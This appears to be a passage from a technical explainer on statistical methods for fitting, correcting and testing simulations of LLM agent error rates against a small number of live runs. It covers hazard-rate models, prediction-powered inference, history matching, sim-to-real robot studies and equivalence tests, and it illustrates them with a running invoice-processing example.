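This is in effect a parametric simulation with one parameter, *h*. Once *h* has been measured, the formula predicts success at every other task length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of the two-hour ones. The longest tasks it completes 80% of the time should be 32% as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Judging by eye, Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, and called for a formal test.

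A later reanalysis fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* that lets the hazard change during the task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

The difference is small near the half-life but very large at high success rates. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks should complete 99% of tasks that take a person just under nine minutes. With *k* at 0.6, that length falls to about half a minute. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% length about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that the data don't show which curve is right, and that the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability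 is deeply uncertain.

However, a falling curve doesn't prove that the hazard falls within any task. In the earlier example, where half the tasks have a 20% error rate and the rest have none, 10% of runs go wrong at the first step. Among runs that are still clean after nine steps, only 2.4% go wrong at the tenth. Each task's error rate stays the same, but most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, so the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce exactly the kind of curve that METR fits, as long as the curve is not too steep. When Zhao fitted a Weibull curve to a simulated mixture of this kind, *k* came out at 0.53, although the true value within each task was 1.

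Running the same task more than once can help distinguish between the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, two independent attempts at it both succeed as often as a single attempt at a task twice as long. Across the whole set of tasks, the curve for "both attempts succeed" should match the single-attempt curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If the hazard falls within tasks, the shift would be at least that large, and if it rises, the shift would be no larger.

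Zhao applied this test to METR's two data releases. No model's shift was clearly greater than one doubling, so the test gave no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the shift was clearly less than one doubling for all five of the most capable models, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer release, it was clearly less than one doubling for nine of the ten most capable models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people rather than estimated.

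The test also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties and that repeated attempts are independent, and METR's data can't confirm either assumption. METR also didn't observe the same task at several lengths, so an apparently rising hazard could simply reflect difficulty for an agent growing faster than human working time. A constant hazard remains a reasonable rough description of how average success falls with length, but whether agents fail at a constant rate as they work is still open.

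### What to build in, and how to measure it

Each of these effects needs something that a simulation with one error rate per step lacks.

| Effect | What the program needs | Live data to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven difficulty | A difficulty drawn once for each task | Several runs of each task |
| Shared weaknesses | The reviewer's miss rate for each type of item | The reviewer's results on the worker's own errors |
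| Dependence on earlier steps | Separate error rates before and after a mistake | The same tasks with and without a planted error |
| Recovery | A chance of repair at each later step | Complete logs of successful and failed runs |

The program below combines uneven difficulty with recovery. Half of its tasks are hard, with a 20% chance of a mistake at each step, and the agent has a 20% chance of repairing a mistake at each later step.

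```python
import random

def ends_correct(steps=10):
    error_rate = 0.20 if random.random() < 0.5 else 0.0
    wrong = False
    for _ in range(steps):
        if wrong:
            wrong = random.random() >= 0.20
        else:
            wrong = random.random() < error_rate
    return not wrong

n = 100_000
print(sum(ends_correct() for _ in range(n)) / n)
```

The program prints about 0.75, compared with 0.55 if the agent never repairs anything. The line that sets `error_rate` has to come before the loop. Inside the loop, it would draw a new difficulty at every step, and the share of correct runs without repairs would fall to the formula's 35%.

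Running the same task more than once is the easiest way to find out which structure a simulation needs. In the example with uneven tasks, 55% of single runs are clean, and two runs of the same task are both clean 51% of the time. In the example where mistakes lead to more mistakes but all tasks are alike, those figures are 60% and 36%. The single-run figures are too close to distinguish the two cases in a small sample, but the paired figures differ by 15 points. The company should run the two attempts at different times, because a temporary fault that affects both would make the task look hard.

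## How can a small number of live runs fit or correct a simulation?

Suppose the invoice company has the budget for 200 live runs of its worker and reviewer. It can use them to fit the simulation's inputs, or it can leave the inputs alone, measure how far off the simulation is on those 200 invoices, and add the difference to the simulation's result. The company can use a fitted simulation to estimate how designs that nobody has run would perform, but only if the simulation's assumptions are right. The correction works even if they are wrong, but only for the design and the kind of invoices that the company ran.

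### How much a few runs can show

Five runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence, with any failure rate up to 45%, because a worker with a 45% failure rate would have a 5% chance of no failures in five runs (0.55⁵). After *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 14% for 20 runs, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

A handful of runs is more useful for detecting a rate that is badly wrong. If the worker gets four out of five invoices wrong, the borrowed 20% error rate is hard to defend, because a worker with that rate would make four or more errors only about 0.7% of the time. A few runs can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody put into the program. All these calculations assume a random sample of the company's invoices, since five runs of the same invoice mostly show how hard that invoice is.

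### Combining live runs with a published rate

Fitting usually starts from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible value of a parameter. Suppose the worker makes 7 errors in its first 20 live runs. The probability of that result is about 5% if the true error rate is 20% and about 18% if it is 35%. The likelihood is highest at 35%, so a company with no other information would use that value.

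This company also has a paper that reports 10 errors in 50 receipts. Bayesian fitting uses the published result as a prior, meaning what the researcher believed before seeing the live data. For a simple error rate, this can be as easy as adding the paper's counts to the company's own, which gives 17 errors in 70, or 24%. But this counts another model's reading of a receipt as equal to a live run on an invoice, and the evidence on transfer doesn't support that. The company can give the paper less weight by using a power prior, which counts each receipt as, say, a fifth of a live run, so that the paper contributes 2 errors in 10.

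| Weight given to the paper | After 20 live runs (7 errors) | After 200 live runs (52 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 24% | 25% |
| One-fifth | 30% | 26% |
| None | 35% | 26% |

The weight matters a lot after 20 runs and hardly at all after 200. The choice of weight is a judgement call, so the company should show its results for several weights.

When there are several published rates, the spread between them can help show how much weight to give them. The five invented studies of reviewers gave a range of 7% to 70% for a new setting, which is about as wide as the uncertainty left after watching a reviewer miss two errors out of seven. All five studies together should therefore count as roughly seven observations of the company's own reviewer, however many items each study examined. If the reviewer then misses 22 of the worker's 52 errors in the live runs, adding the prior's two misses in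 seven only moves the estimate from 42% to 41%.

### The same result from different parameters

The simulation's original rates, 20% for the worker and 30% for the reviewer, give 6% wrong items, but so would 40% and 15%. A company that records only the final database can't tell these cases apart. With more invoices, it could estimate the product of the two rates more precisely, but not either rate separately.

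A Bayesian fit will still return a value for each parameter. If the prior is centred on 20% and 30% and the live result is near 6%, the fitted values will stay close to 20% and 30%. The company might mistake this for confirmation, which would matter as soon as it removed the reviewer.

To estimate the parameters separately, the company has to measure the intermediate step. Someone who checks the worker's figures before the reviewer sees them would find about 20 errors per 100 invoices in one case and 40 in the other. This takes more grading but no more runs. Agents that repair their own mistakes raise the same problem. An agent that errs on 10% of steps and repairs 70% of its errors leaves errors in 3% of steps, and so does one that errs on 5% and repairs 40%. The company needs a log of the steps to tell these agents apart, because the share of correct final results isn't enough.

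### Discarding values that don't fit

A researcher can keep every set of parameters that is compatible with the data instead of choosing one best set. History matching does this by searching the whole range of parameter values and discarding those that are very unlikely to reproduce the live results. Engineers first developed it for simulations of oil reservoirs. *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* describes the search as a series of waves, each of which examines only the values that the earlier waves kept. The remaining values are called "non-implausible" because a later wave may still remove them.

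A common measure of implausibility is the gap between the simulated and live results, divided by the standard deviation of everything that makes the comparison uncertain. Researchers often discard parameter values that score above 3. In the company's 200 live runs, 22 items (11%) were wrong when they reached the user, and the worker erred on 52 (26%). Sampling error has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the final result and 3.1 for the worker's errors. If the company allows a further standard deviation of 1 point for the simulation's own imperfections, the combined standard deviations are 2.4 and 3.3 points.

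| Worker's error rate | Reviewer's miss rate | Simulated result | Score on final result | Score on worker's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 42% | 11% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 15% | 6% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The final results alone rule out only the last row. The worker's own errors also rule out the combination of 40% and 15%. The published rates of 20% and 30% pass both checks, so even 200 runs leave a wide range of possible values.

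According to *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models*, history matching tests whether any parameter values give an acceptable match and, if so, identifies them. If a simulation has a structural error, there may be none. For example, the agent with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks completes 55% of ten-step tasks and 50% of fifty-step tasks without a mistake. A simulation with a constant error rate of 5.7% per step matches the ten-step result but gives 5% for fifty steps. At a rate of 1.4%, it matches the fifty-step result but gives 87% for ten steps. With enough live runs at both lengths, history matching would rule out every rate and show that the program itself needs changing, whereas ordinary likelihood fitting would return a compromise between the two rates. A large enough allowance for imperfection can make any simulation acceptable, so the researcher should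 set the allowance before seeing the results.

When a simulation is slow, researchers approximate it with an emulator, a statistical model that predicts its output for parameter values they haven't tried. *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) reports that many studies of disease lack any formal calibration, partly because their simulations take so long to run. A virtual environment full of real LLM agents may also be slow enough to need an emulator, though a program that only draws random numbers is not.

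### A separate term for the simulation's own error

History matching allows for the simulation's imperfection with a single number. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed estimating the imperfection from the data, along with the parameters. Researchers had usually fitted a simulation by trial and error and then made predictions as if the fitted values were exact. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted the predictions to include the remaining uncertainty about the parameters, and to correct for errors that persist even when the parameters have their best values. Their model is

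observation = simulator output + discrepancy + noise

The simulator output is calculated at the best parameter values. The discrepancy is the systematic gap that remains, and it can vary with the conditions. The noise varies between repeats of the same observation. The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* illustrates the model with a plastic ball dropped three times from each of 21 heights. A simulator that includes gravity and drag but ignores disturbances in the air may have a systematic error that depends on the height. Drops from the same height differ only through noise, so repeating them helps separate noise from discrepancy. Running an agent several times on the same task serves the same purpose.

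Kennedy and O'Hagan model the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions produce similar discrepancies. For the agent with easy and hard tasks, the condition that matters is the number of steps. A simulation that uses the agent's true average error rate of 10% per step underestimates the share of clean runs by 7 percentage points at 5 steps, 20 at 10 steps and 38 at 20 steps. A smooth curve through these three gaps correctly predicts a gap of 31 points at 15 steps. At 50 steps the true gap is almost 50 points, but no curve fitted to the three measured gaps can be trusted that far beyond them. A Gaussian process with a mean of zero, the usual choice, would even predict that the gap shrinks back towards zero.

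Besides making predictions worse, leaving out the discrepancy can make parameter estimates both wrong and overconfident, as Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show in a simple example. The agent's constant-rate simulation has the same problem. Fitted to 1,000 ten-step runs, it gives an error rate of 5.7% per step, with a 95% range of about 5.2% to 6.3%. The true average is 10%, and more runs would only narrow the range around the wrong value.

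But including a discrepancy creates another case where the data can't separate the parameters. A per-step error rate of 5.7% with no discrepancy at ten steps fits the ten-step results as well as a rate of 10% with a discrepancy of 20 points. Adding other task lengths doesn't resolve this if the discrepancy can take any shape, because for any error rate there is some discrepancy curve that fits the results. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) concludes that separating them requires assumptions about the form of the simulation's error, and that without these the prior can keep influencing the fitted parameters however much data the researcher collects. In their example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan predicted correctly within the range of the data once they included a discrepancy, but recovered the true parameters only when they also had realistic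 prior knowledge about it. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) likewise describes the method as unstable for finding parameters and more robust for prediction.

The exact error rate the method produces therefore matters little if a company only wants to predict results for 15-step tasks. To find the error rate itself, the company should measure it from logs of individual steps, then hold it fixed while estimating the discrepancy.

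Kennedy and O'Hagan designed their model for simulators that give the same output every time. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) warns that the discrepancy needs different treatment when reality is random, and that a full Bayesian analysis may then be too computationally demanding to be practical. For AI evaluations, applying the equation to rates is usually simplest. The simulated rate is almost exact after a million quick runs, so nearly all the noise comes from the few live ones.

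### Correcting the result

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a simulation's result without changing the simulation. It starts from the identity that the average live result equals the average simulated result plus the average of live minus simulated results over the same cases.

average live outcome = average simulated outcome + average of (live − simulated)

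The company can estimate the first term on the right from thousands of simulated items, and the second from a few items that it runs both in simulation and on the live model.

estimate = mean simulated outcome over many items + mean (live − simulated) over a few items

Suppose a company has an archive of 10,000 invoices with known correct figures, and simulates its live process by running a cheaper model on each one. The simulation gets 6% wrong. The company then picks 200 of these invoices at random and also runs them live. On these, the simulation gets 14 wrong (7%) and the live process gets 22 wrong (11%). The difference is 4 percentage points, so the company adds 4 points to the simulation's 6% and estimates that the live process would get 10% of the whole archive wrong.

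The live runs alone would have given 11%. The estimate is lower because the simulation got 7% wrong on the 200 invoices but only 6% on the whole archive, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly harder than usual. The simulation's overall bias cancels in the subtraction. For this to work, the live items must be a random sample of the items the company cares about, and the company must keep these live runs separate from any it used to fit the simulation.

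The correction can add more noise than it removes if the simulation is poor. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the simulated results a weight *w*.

estimate = live mean + *w* × (simulated mean over all items − simulated mean over the live items)

At *w* = 0 the estimate uses only the live runs, and at *w* = 1 it is the full correction. Let σ_L² be the variance of the live outcomes, σ_S² the variance of the simulated ones, *c* their covariance and *n* the number of live items. With very many simulated items, the mean over all items is practically exact, and the variance of the estimate is

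(σ_L² + *w*²σ_S² − 2*wc*) / *n*

This is smallest when *w* = *c* / σ_S². Substituting that value leaves

σ_L² (1 − ρ²) / *n*

where ρ is the correlation between live and simulated outcomes on the same item. The live runs alone would have a variance of σ_L² / *n*, so each live run is now worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) runs.

| Correlation | Value of one live run |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
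| 0.9 | 5.3 |

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) use this to plan sample sizes in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. They show that predictions reduce the number of live observations a study needs by a fraction of about ρ². When estimating an average from a large sample, ρ² is also the largest reduction possible, so a better formula can't make up for a low correlation.

A correlation of 0.7 is hard to reach when errors are rare. In the invented example, the company would reach about 0.72 if 13 of the 14 invoices with errors in the simulation also had errors in the live runs. The best weight would be close to 1, and the 95% range would shrink from 7–15% with live runs alone to 7–13%. A simulation that made the same number of errors on other invoices would be no use for narrowing the range.

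*PPI++* is designed to give an estimate that is never worse than one from the live data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee holds only in large samples, because the best weight for the simulated outcomes has to be estimated from the same few live runs. For normally distributed data and *n* live runs, the correlation between simulated and live outcomes must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) for the correction to help, which is 0.24 for 20 runs. If the simulated outcomes are unrelated to the live ones, a version that estimates the weight on one half of the data and applies it to the other multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(*n* − 2), an increase of 11% for 20 runs and 1% for 200.

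Using the same runs for both steps causes a less visible problem. The usual formula then always gives a narrower range than the live data alone would, even when the estimate has become less accurate. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labelled cases, Mani and colleagues found that these ranges contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ranges from the labelled cases alone. With a few hundred live runs, these problems are small. With 20, the company should use the method only if it has good reason to expect a high correlation.

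### Simulations that ignore the item

This correction doesn't help with the original program, which draws the worker's and reviewer's mistakes at random. The program gives every invoice the same 6% chance of ending up wrong, whether the scan is perfect or unreadable. Its result for a particular invoice is therefore uncorrelated with the live result, even if 6% is exactly right. The best weight is then zero, which leaves the mean of the live runs. A full correction would add the simulation's variance to that of the live runs. With a live rate of 11% and a simulated rate of 6%, 200 live runs would then be only as precise as about 127 uncorrected ones.

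A parametric simulation can correlate somewhat with live results if its rates depend on the item. In the earlier example with equal numbers of hard and easy invoices, 17.5% of the hard ones and 0.5% of the easy ones were wrong when they reached the user. A program given these rates and each invoice's type would have a correlation of about 0.3, which makes each live run worth 1.1 runs without the simulation. This requires the program to output the probability of error for each invoice. If it instead draws a random outcome with that probability, the correlation falls to about 0.09 and the gain to less than 1%.

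Simulated predictions may help more with comparing two designs than with estimating a single rate. Chen, Guo and Li show that when a study tries two options on the same items, the gain from using predictions depends on how well they track the difference between the options. A simulation could be mediocre at predicting which invoices go wrong but good at predicting which ones a reviewer would correct. A program that draws every outcome from the same fixed rates can't predict either.

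### Robots in imperfect simulators

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the correction on robots, with physical trials as the live runs. They tested two policies, or control programs, that make a robot arm pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For each evaluation, they paired 60 real results with simulated ones and added hundreds or thousands more simulations. Their method, SureSim, then calculated a range for the policy's average score.

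| Policy and test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

According to the formula for the best weight, a correlation of 0.72 should cut the number of live runs needed by about half. SureSim achieved a smaller reduction, probably because it always applies the full correction and uses wider ranges that are guaranteed to hold for small samples. Adding more simulations also stopped helping beyond a certain point, because the 60 pairs limited how precisely the simulator's bias could be estimated.

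The last two rows come from the same policy in the same simulator, but for one of them Badithela and colleagues left out the fourth starting position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. The robot usually succeeded from the other three, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences between them. Much of the correlation had come from the gap between the hard position and the easy ones. A correlation therefore applies only to the set of tasks it was measured on, and a company that measures it on a mix of easy and hard invoices shouldn't expect the same value on the hard ones alone.

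The researchers also had to make the pairs comparable, so they used the same random seed in both settings and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real one. For an LLM agent, averaging several simulated runs of each task would reduce chance variation in the same way.

The calculation assumes that the additional simulated objects represent the same population as the real ones, but they came from online collections. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects whose type or shape had no counterpart among the real ones, which makes the assumption more reasonable but doesn't guarantee it.

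### Which claims can a simulation support?

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for correcting simulations. It examines studies in which LLMs take the place of participants in psychology experiments and surveys. Many of these studies rely on what the paper calls heuristic validation. The researcher shows that simulated and human answers agree in one setting, perhaps after improving the prompts, and then uses the simulation in a related setting without human data.

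Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement on known experiments can't rule out systematic bias. The model may have seen those experiments in training, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about new ones. Even a model that predicts individual answers well can give a wrong estimate of an effect. If its answers are slightly too high for one political group and slightly too low for another, the errors may average out to zero while the estimated difference between the groups is wrong. They cite Egami and colleagues, who showed that labels that were 90% accurate could lead to an estimate with a bias of about 30%, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To exclude such errors, a researcher would have to know how people answer in the new setting, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

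Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published experiments and reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also found significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people, depending on the model. A researcher who looked only at the successful replications would greatly overestimate what the simulation can show.

Hullman and colleagues use the term "statistical calibration" for methods such as prediction-powered inference, which use human answers from the target population to remove the simulation's bias. Because these methods don't require the simulation to be accurate, Hullman and colleagues accept them for confirmatory research, in which a researcher tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. The methods' assumptions are explicit, so readers can check, for example, whether the human sample represents the population.

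So far the gains have been small. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. By the formula for averages, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias reliably might be just as happy using that data alone. For the invoice company's original program, the answer is clearly yes.

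This argument applies directly to simulated chatbot users, and it also applies to error rates borrowed from published studies. A simulation that matched live results for last year's worker model may be biased for this year's, and no amount of past agreement can rule that out. However, a simulation used only to screen designs for a later live trial doesn't need a statistical guarantee.

Hullman and colleagues defend this kind of exploratory use. Researchers can use simulations to compare many versions of an experiment and test the most promising with people, find instructions that participants might misunderstand, try out an analysis on artificial data, or choose which old findings to replicate first. But they warn that a simulated ranking is less precise than it looks, especially when the true differences are small. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, the LLM got the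 direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories routinely publish their simulated rankings next to the final human results, so others can learn how far to trust such rankings in each field.

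## How is a simulation tested against live behaviour?

The invoice company has fitted its simulation to 200 live runs, so the simulation should match those runs. To test whether it also predicts unseen results, the company needs new live runs, predictions fixed beforehand and a rule for how closely the predictions must match the results.

### From the claim to the comparison

The company starts by writing down the claim it wants to test, which must be specific enough that live results could show it to be false. "The simulation is accurate" is too vague. Two testable claims are "with the reviewer, between 3% and 9% of items will reach the user with errors" and "the reviewer will leave fewer errors than the more expensive worker". Testing the first requires a precise live error rate for one design. Testing the second requires live runs of both designs, but only to establish which has the lower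 error rate.

Next, the company freezes the simulation's code and parameters and the grader's instructions, and records its predictions with a date. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, along with the scoring rule and statistical tests, before OpenAI released the model. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found that their data listed one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a mistake that favoured their method. They corrected it and published the results for every stage. Without the dated record, readers couldn't tell such a correction from a change made to improve the results.

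The live conditions must not have been used in calibration, and they should include those where the simulated results differ most between designs or between competing assumptions. For example, the constant-rate simulation of the agent with easy and hard tasks can match the live results at ten steps but, at fifty steps, predict 5% clean runs instead of 50%. Twenty live runs at fifty steps would almost certainly reveal this fault, whereas hundreds more at ten steps wouldn't.

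The simulated and live tests need the same tasks and the same grader. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests five models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It pairs each of nine simulated tasks with a real one that requires the same skill and has the same criterion for success, so differences in results are less likely to come from differences in the tasks.

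A parametric simulation has no outputs to grade, so its 6% is a rate of actual errors, whereas the live rate is the share of items that a grader flags. If the grader catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of correct items, a true error rate of 6% produces a live rate of 9.5%. The company should either add the grader's mistakes to the simulation or correct the live rate before comparing the two.

### Levels and rankings

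Suppose a simulation predicts error rates of 6%, 8% and 12% for three designs, and the live rates are 15%, 18% and 25%. The simulation ranks the designs correctly but underestimates all three error rates. Some measures show this and others don't.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average absolute difference | 10.7 points |
| Multiplicative error | 2.1 to 2.5 times |
| Pearson correlation | 0.999 |
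| Spearman rank correlation | 1 (perfect) |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0 (perfect) |

The absolute difference is easy to interpret, but it hides large relative errors in rare behaviour. A forecast of 1 case in 100,000 is only 0.002 percentage points below a live rate of 3 in 100,000, yet it misses two-thirds of the cases. Multiplicative error, the larger rate divided by the smaller, is 3 here. It is undefined when the live count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half an event to the count and one run to the total. The result then depends heavily on the number of runs. If the predicted rate is 6%, the multiplicative error is about 6 with no errors in 50 runs and about 60 with no errors in 500.

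For their statistical tests, Williams and colleagues instead score each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. For *K* events in *N* cases, a forecast *p* receives

score = −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

and the lower score wins. Averaged over many behaviours, this score mostly reflects the common ones. When they compared two forecasts for 20 behaviours, the difference in score for fabricated facts was about 70 times the difference for extremist content, although the rate of extremist content had changed far more in relative terms.

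Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope and level. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that noise alone can change it drastically when all the candidates perform about equally well. Pooling several tasks can also make a poor simulator look good. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because rankings of the four methods on any one task are unstable. Suppose two methods score 90% and 80% on an easy task in simulation but 80% and 90% live, and 20% and 10% on a hard task in simulation but 10% and 20% live. The pooled correlation is 0.96, even though the simulator ranks the methods wrongly on both tasks. *H2RBench* therefore also reports a ranking measure for each task.

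Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so swapping two candidates with nearly equal live results lowers the correlation as much as swapping two with very different results. To fix this, Li and colleagues proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) in their work on SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for testing robot-control programs. For each pair of candidates, the violation is zero if the simulator orders them correctly, and otherwise it is the difference between their live results.

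MMRV = average, over all candidates, of each candidate's largest violation

In the invoice company's earlier comparison, the simulation ranked the reviewer ahead of the expensive worker, but in live use the reviewer left 11% of items wrong and the expensive worker left 9%. The violation is 2 points for each of these two designs and 0 for the worker alone, so the MMRV is the mean of the three, 1.3 points. If the live rates had been 16% and 1%, the MMRV would have been 10 points. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

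The two measures can disagree about which simulator is better. For changes in lighting and image quality, the *Practical Recipe* study reports a higher Spearman correlation for SIMPLER than for REALM, another simulator (0.7 against 0.6), but also a worse MMRV (0.102 against 0.046). SIMPLER made fewer ranking mistakes, but they involved models whose real success rates differed more. Both comparisons are uncertain because the study's 1,115 real runs amount to about 56 for each model and kind of change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

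### Which cases fail, and how

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds with simulated users on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, but with real users on 50% of each. If the two kinds are equally common, both averages are 50%. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, adapted a measure called expected calibration error to expose this. They sort tasks by difficulty and calculate

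calibration error = sum over levels of (share of live runs at that level) × |live success − simulated success|

The example gives 30 points. In a study of a customer-service agent, simulated users made the agent look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, chance differences add up instead of cancelling. With 20 live runs at a level and a true success rate of 50%, even a perfect simulation would show an average gap of about 9 points. Sorting tasks into levels can also produce a gap. Seshadri and colleagues set the levels by running each task five times with a simulated user. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% level. If the same five runs also supply the simulated success rate, the agent will seem to do better with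 real users at that level even when real and simulated users behave the same way. Measuring the simulated success rate on new runs after the sorting would remove this effect.

For outcomes such as the length of a conversation, researchers compare whole distributions. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's share. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift in outcomes that would turn one distribution into the other. If every simulated conversation lasts 10 turns and every live one lasts 11, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only one turn. Two distributions can also be identical even though different tasks fail. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore pairs simulated and human conversations. When both fail, it compares whether the user, the agent or the environment was to blame, and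 if the agent was to blame both times, it also compares the type of failure.

Some studies combine several measures into one score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) introduced such an index and used it to compare 31 LLM-simulated users with 451 real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses a version with five parts. Four measure how closely simulated users behave like people in conversation, and the fifth measures calibration error. If the parts count equally, a simulator whose calibration error is 10 points worse loses only 2 points on the index. A company that wants to predict success rates should look at calibration error separately, because simulated users can match people's style of communication without being equally difficult to serve, as *MIMESIS* notes.

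A discriminator test asks a judge to tell simulated transcripts from live ones. In Williams and colleagues' version, an LLM reads the shared beginning of a coding session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and picks the one it thinks is real. If it picks the simulated ending half the time, it can't tell them apart. The judge may succeed by spotting an irrelevant difference, such as the date format, so its success doesn't prove that the simulated error rate is wrong. Fooling the judge also proves little about rare failures. If a serious failure occurs in one live session in 1,000 and never in the simulation, a judge that recognised only this failure and otherwise guessed would be right 50.05% of the time.

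### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose the company runs 50 new invoices and three end up wrong. That is the predicted 6%, and a statistical test finds no significant difference. But the 95% interval for the live rate runs from about 2% to 16%. If the true rate were 12%, twice the prediction, a test on 50 runs would detect the difference only about one time in four. If failing to find a difference counted as a match, a company could make its simulation more likely to pass by collecting less data.

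An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The company first states a margin, the largest error it could tolerate, for example 3 percentage points. The test starts from the assumption that the live rate differs from the prediction by at least that much, and the data have to rule this out. In practice, the company calculates a 90% interval for the live rate and checks whether all of it lies between 3% and 9%. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each limit, each at the 5% level.)

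| Live errors | 90% interval | Significantly different from 6%? | Shown to be within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 50 (6%) | 2.4% to 14.1% | No | No |
| 33 in 550 (6%) | 4.5% to 7.9% | No | Yes |
| 22 in 200 (11%) | 7.9% to 15.2% | Yes | No |
| 350 in 5,000 (7%) | 6.4% to 7.6% | Yes | Yes |

The company should report the first row as inconclusive. In the last row, the simulation is certainly a little wrong but still good enough for this purpose. The company has to base the margin on the decision and set it before seeing the data, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that lets the simulation pass. If the company would need a second human checker once errors exceed 9%, the natural upper limit is 9%.

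The number of runs needed depends mostly on how small a difference the company needs to detect. If the simulation predicts a rate of 6%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference takes about 150 runs when the live rate is 12%, 550 when it is 9% and 4,600 when it is 7%. An equivalence test with a margin of 3 percentage points also takes about 550 runs for an 80% chance of passing, even if the prediction is exactly right. With that many runs, if the true live rate is 7.5%, well inside the margin, the simulation will pass only about a third of the time.

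Comparing two live designs takes more invoices. Distinguishing an 11% failure rate from a 9% one requires about 3,500 invoices for each design, or fewer if both process the same invoices and tend to fail on the same ones. The company may be unable to run a test large enough to detect such a small difference. If so, it can't tell whether the simulation ranked the two designs correctly.

All these figures depend on the runs being independent. If the company runs 55 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3, the 550 runs give only about as much precision as 150 independent runs.

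### Finding where the error comes from

When a simulation fails its test, the company can look for the part to repair by simulating a system whose live behaviour it already knows. Suppose a simulation of last month's process gives 8% wrong items where the records show 11%. The models and invoices are the same in both, so the 3-point gap must come from the simulation. Williams and colleagues used this control by having GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. It also helps to split the live records at random and compare the halves, treating one as if it were the simulation. The gap between them shows how large a gap chance alone produces, whichever measure the company uses.

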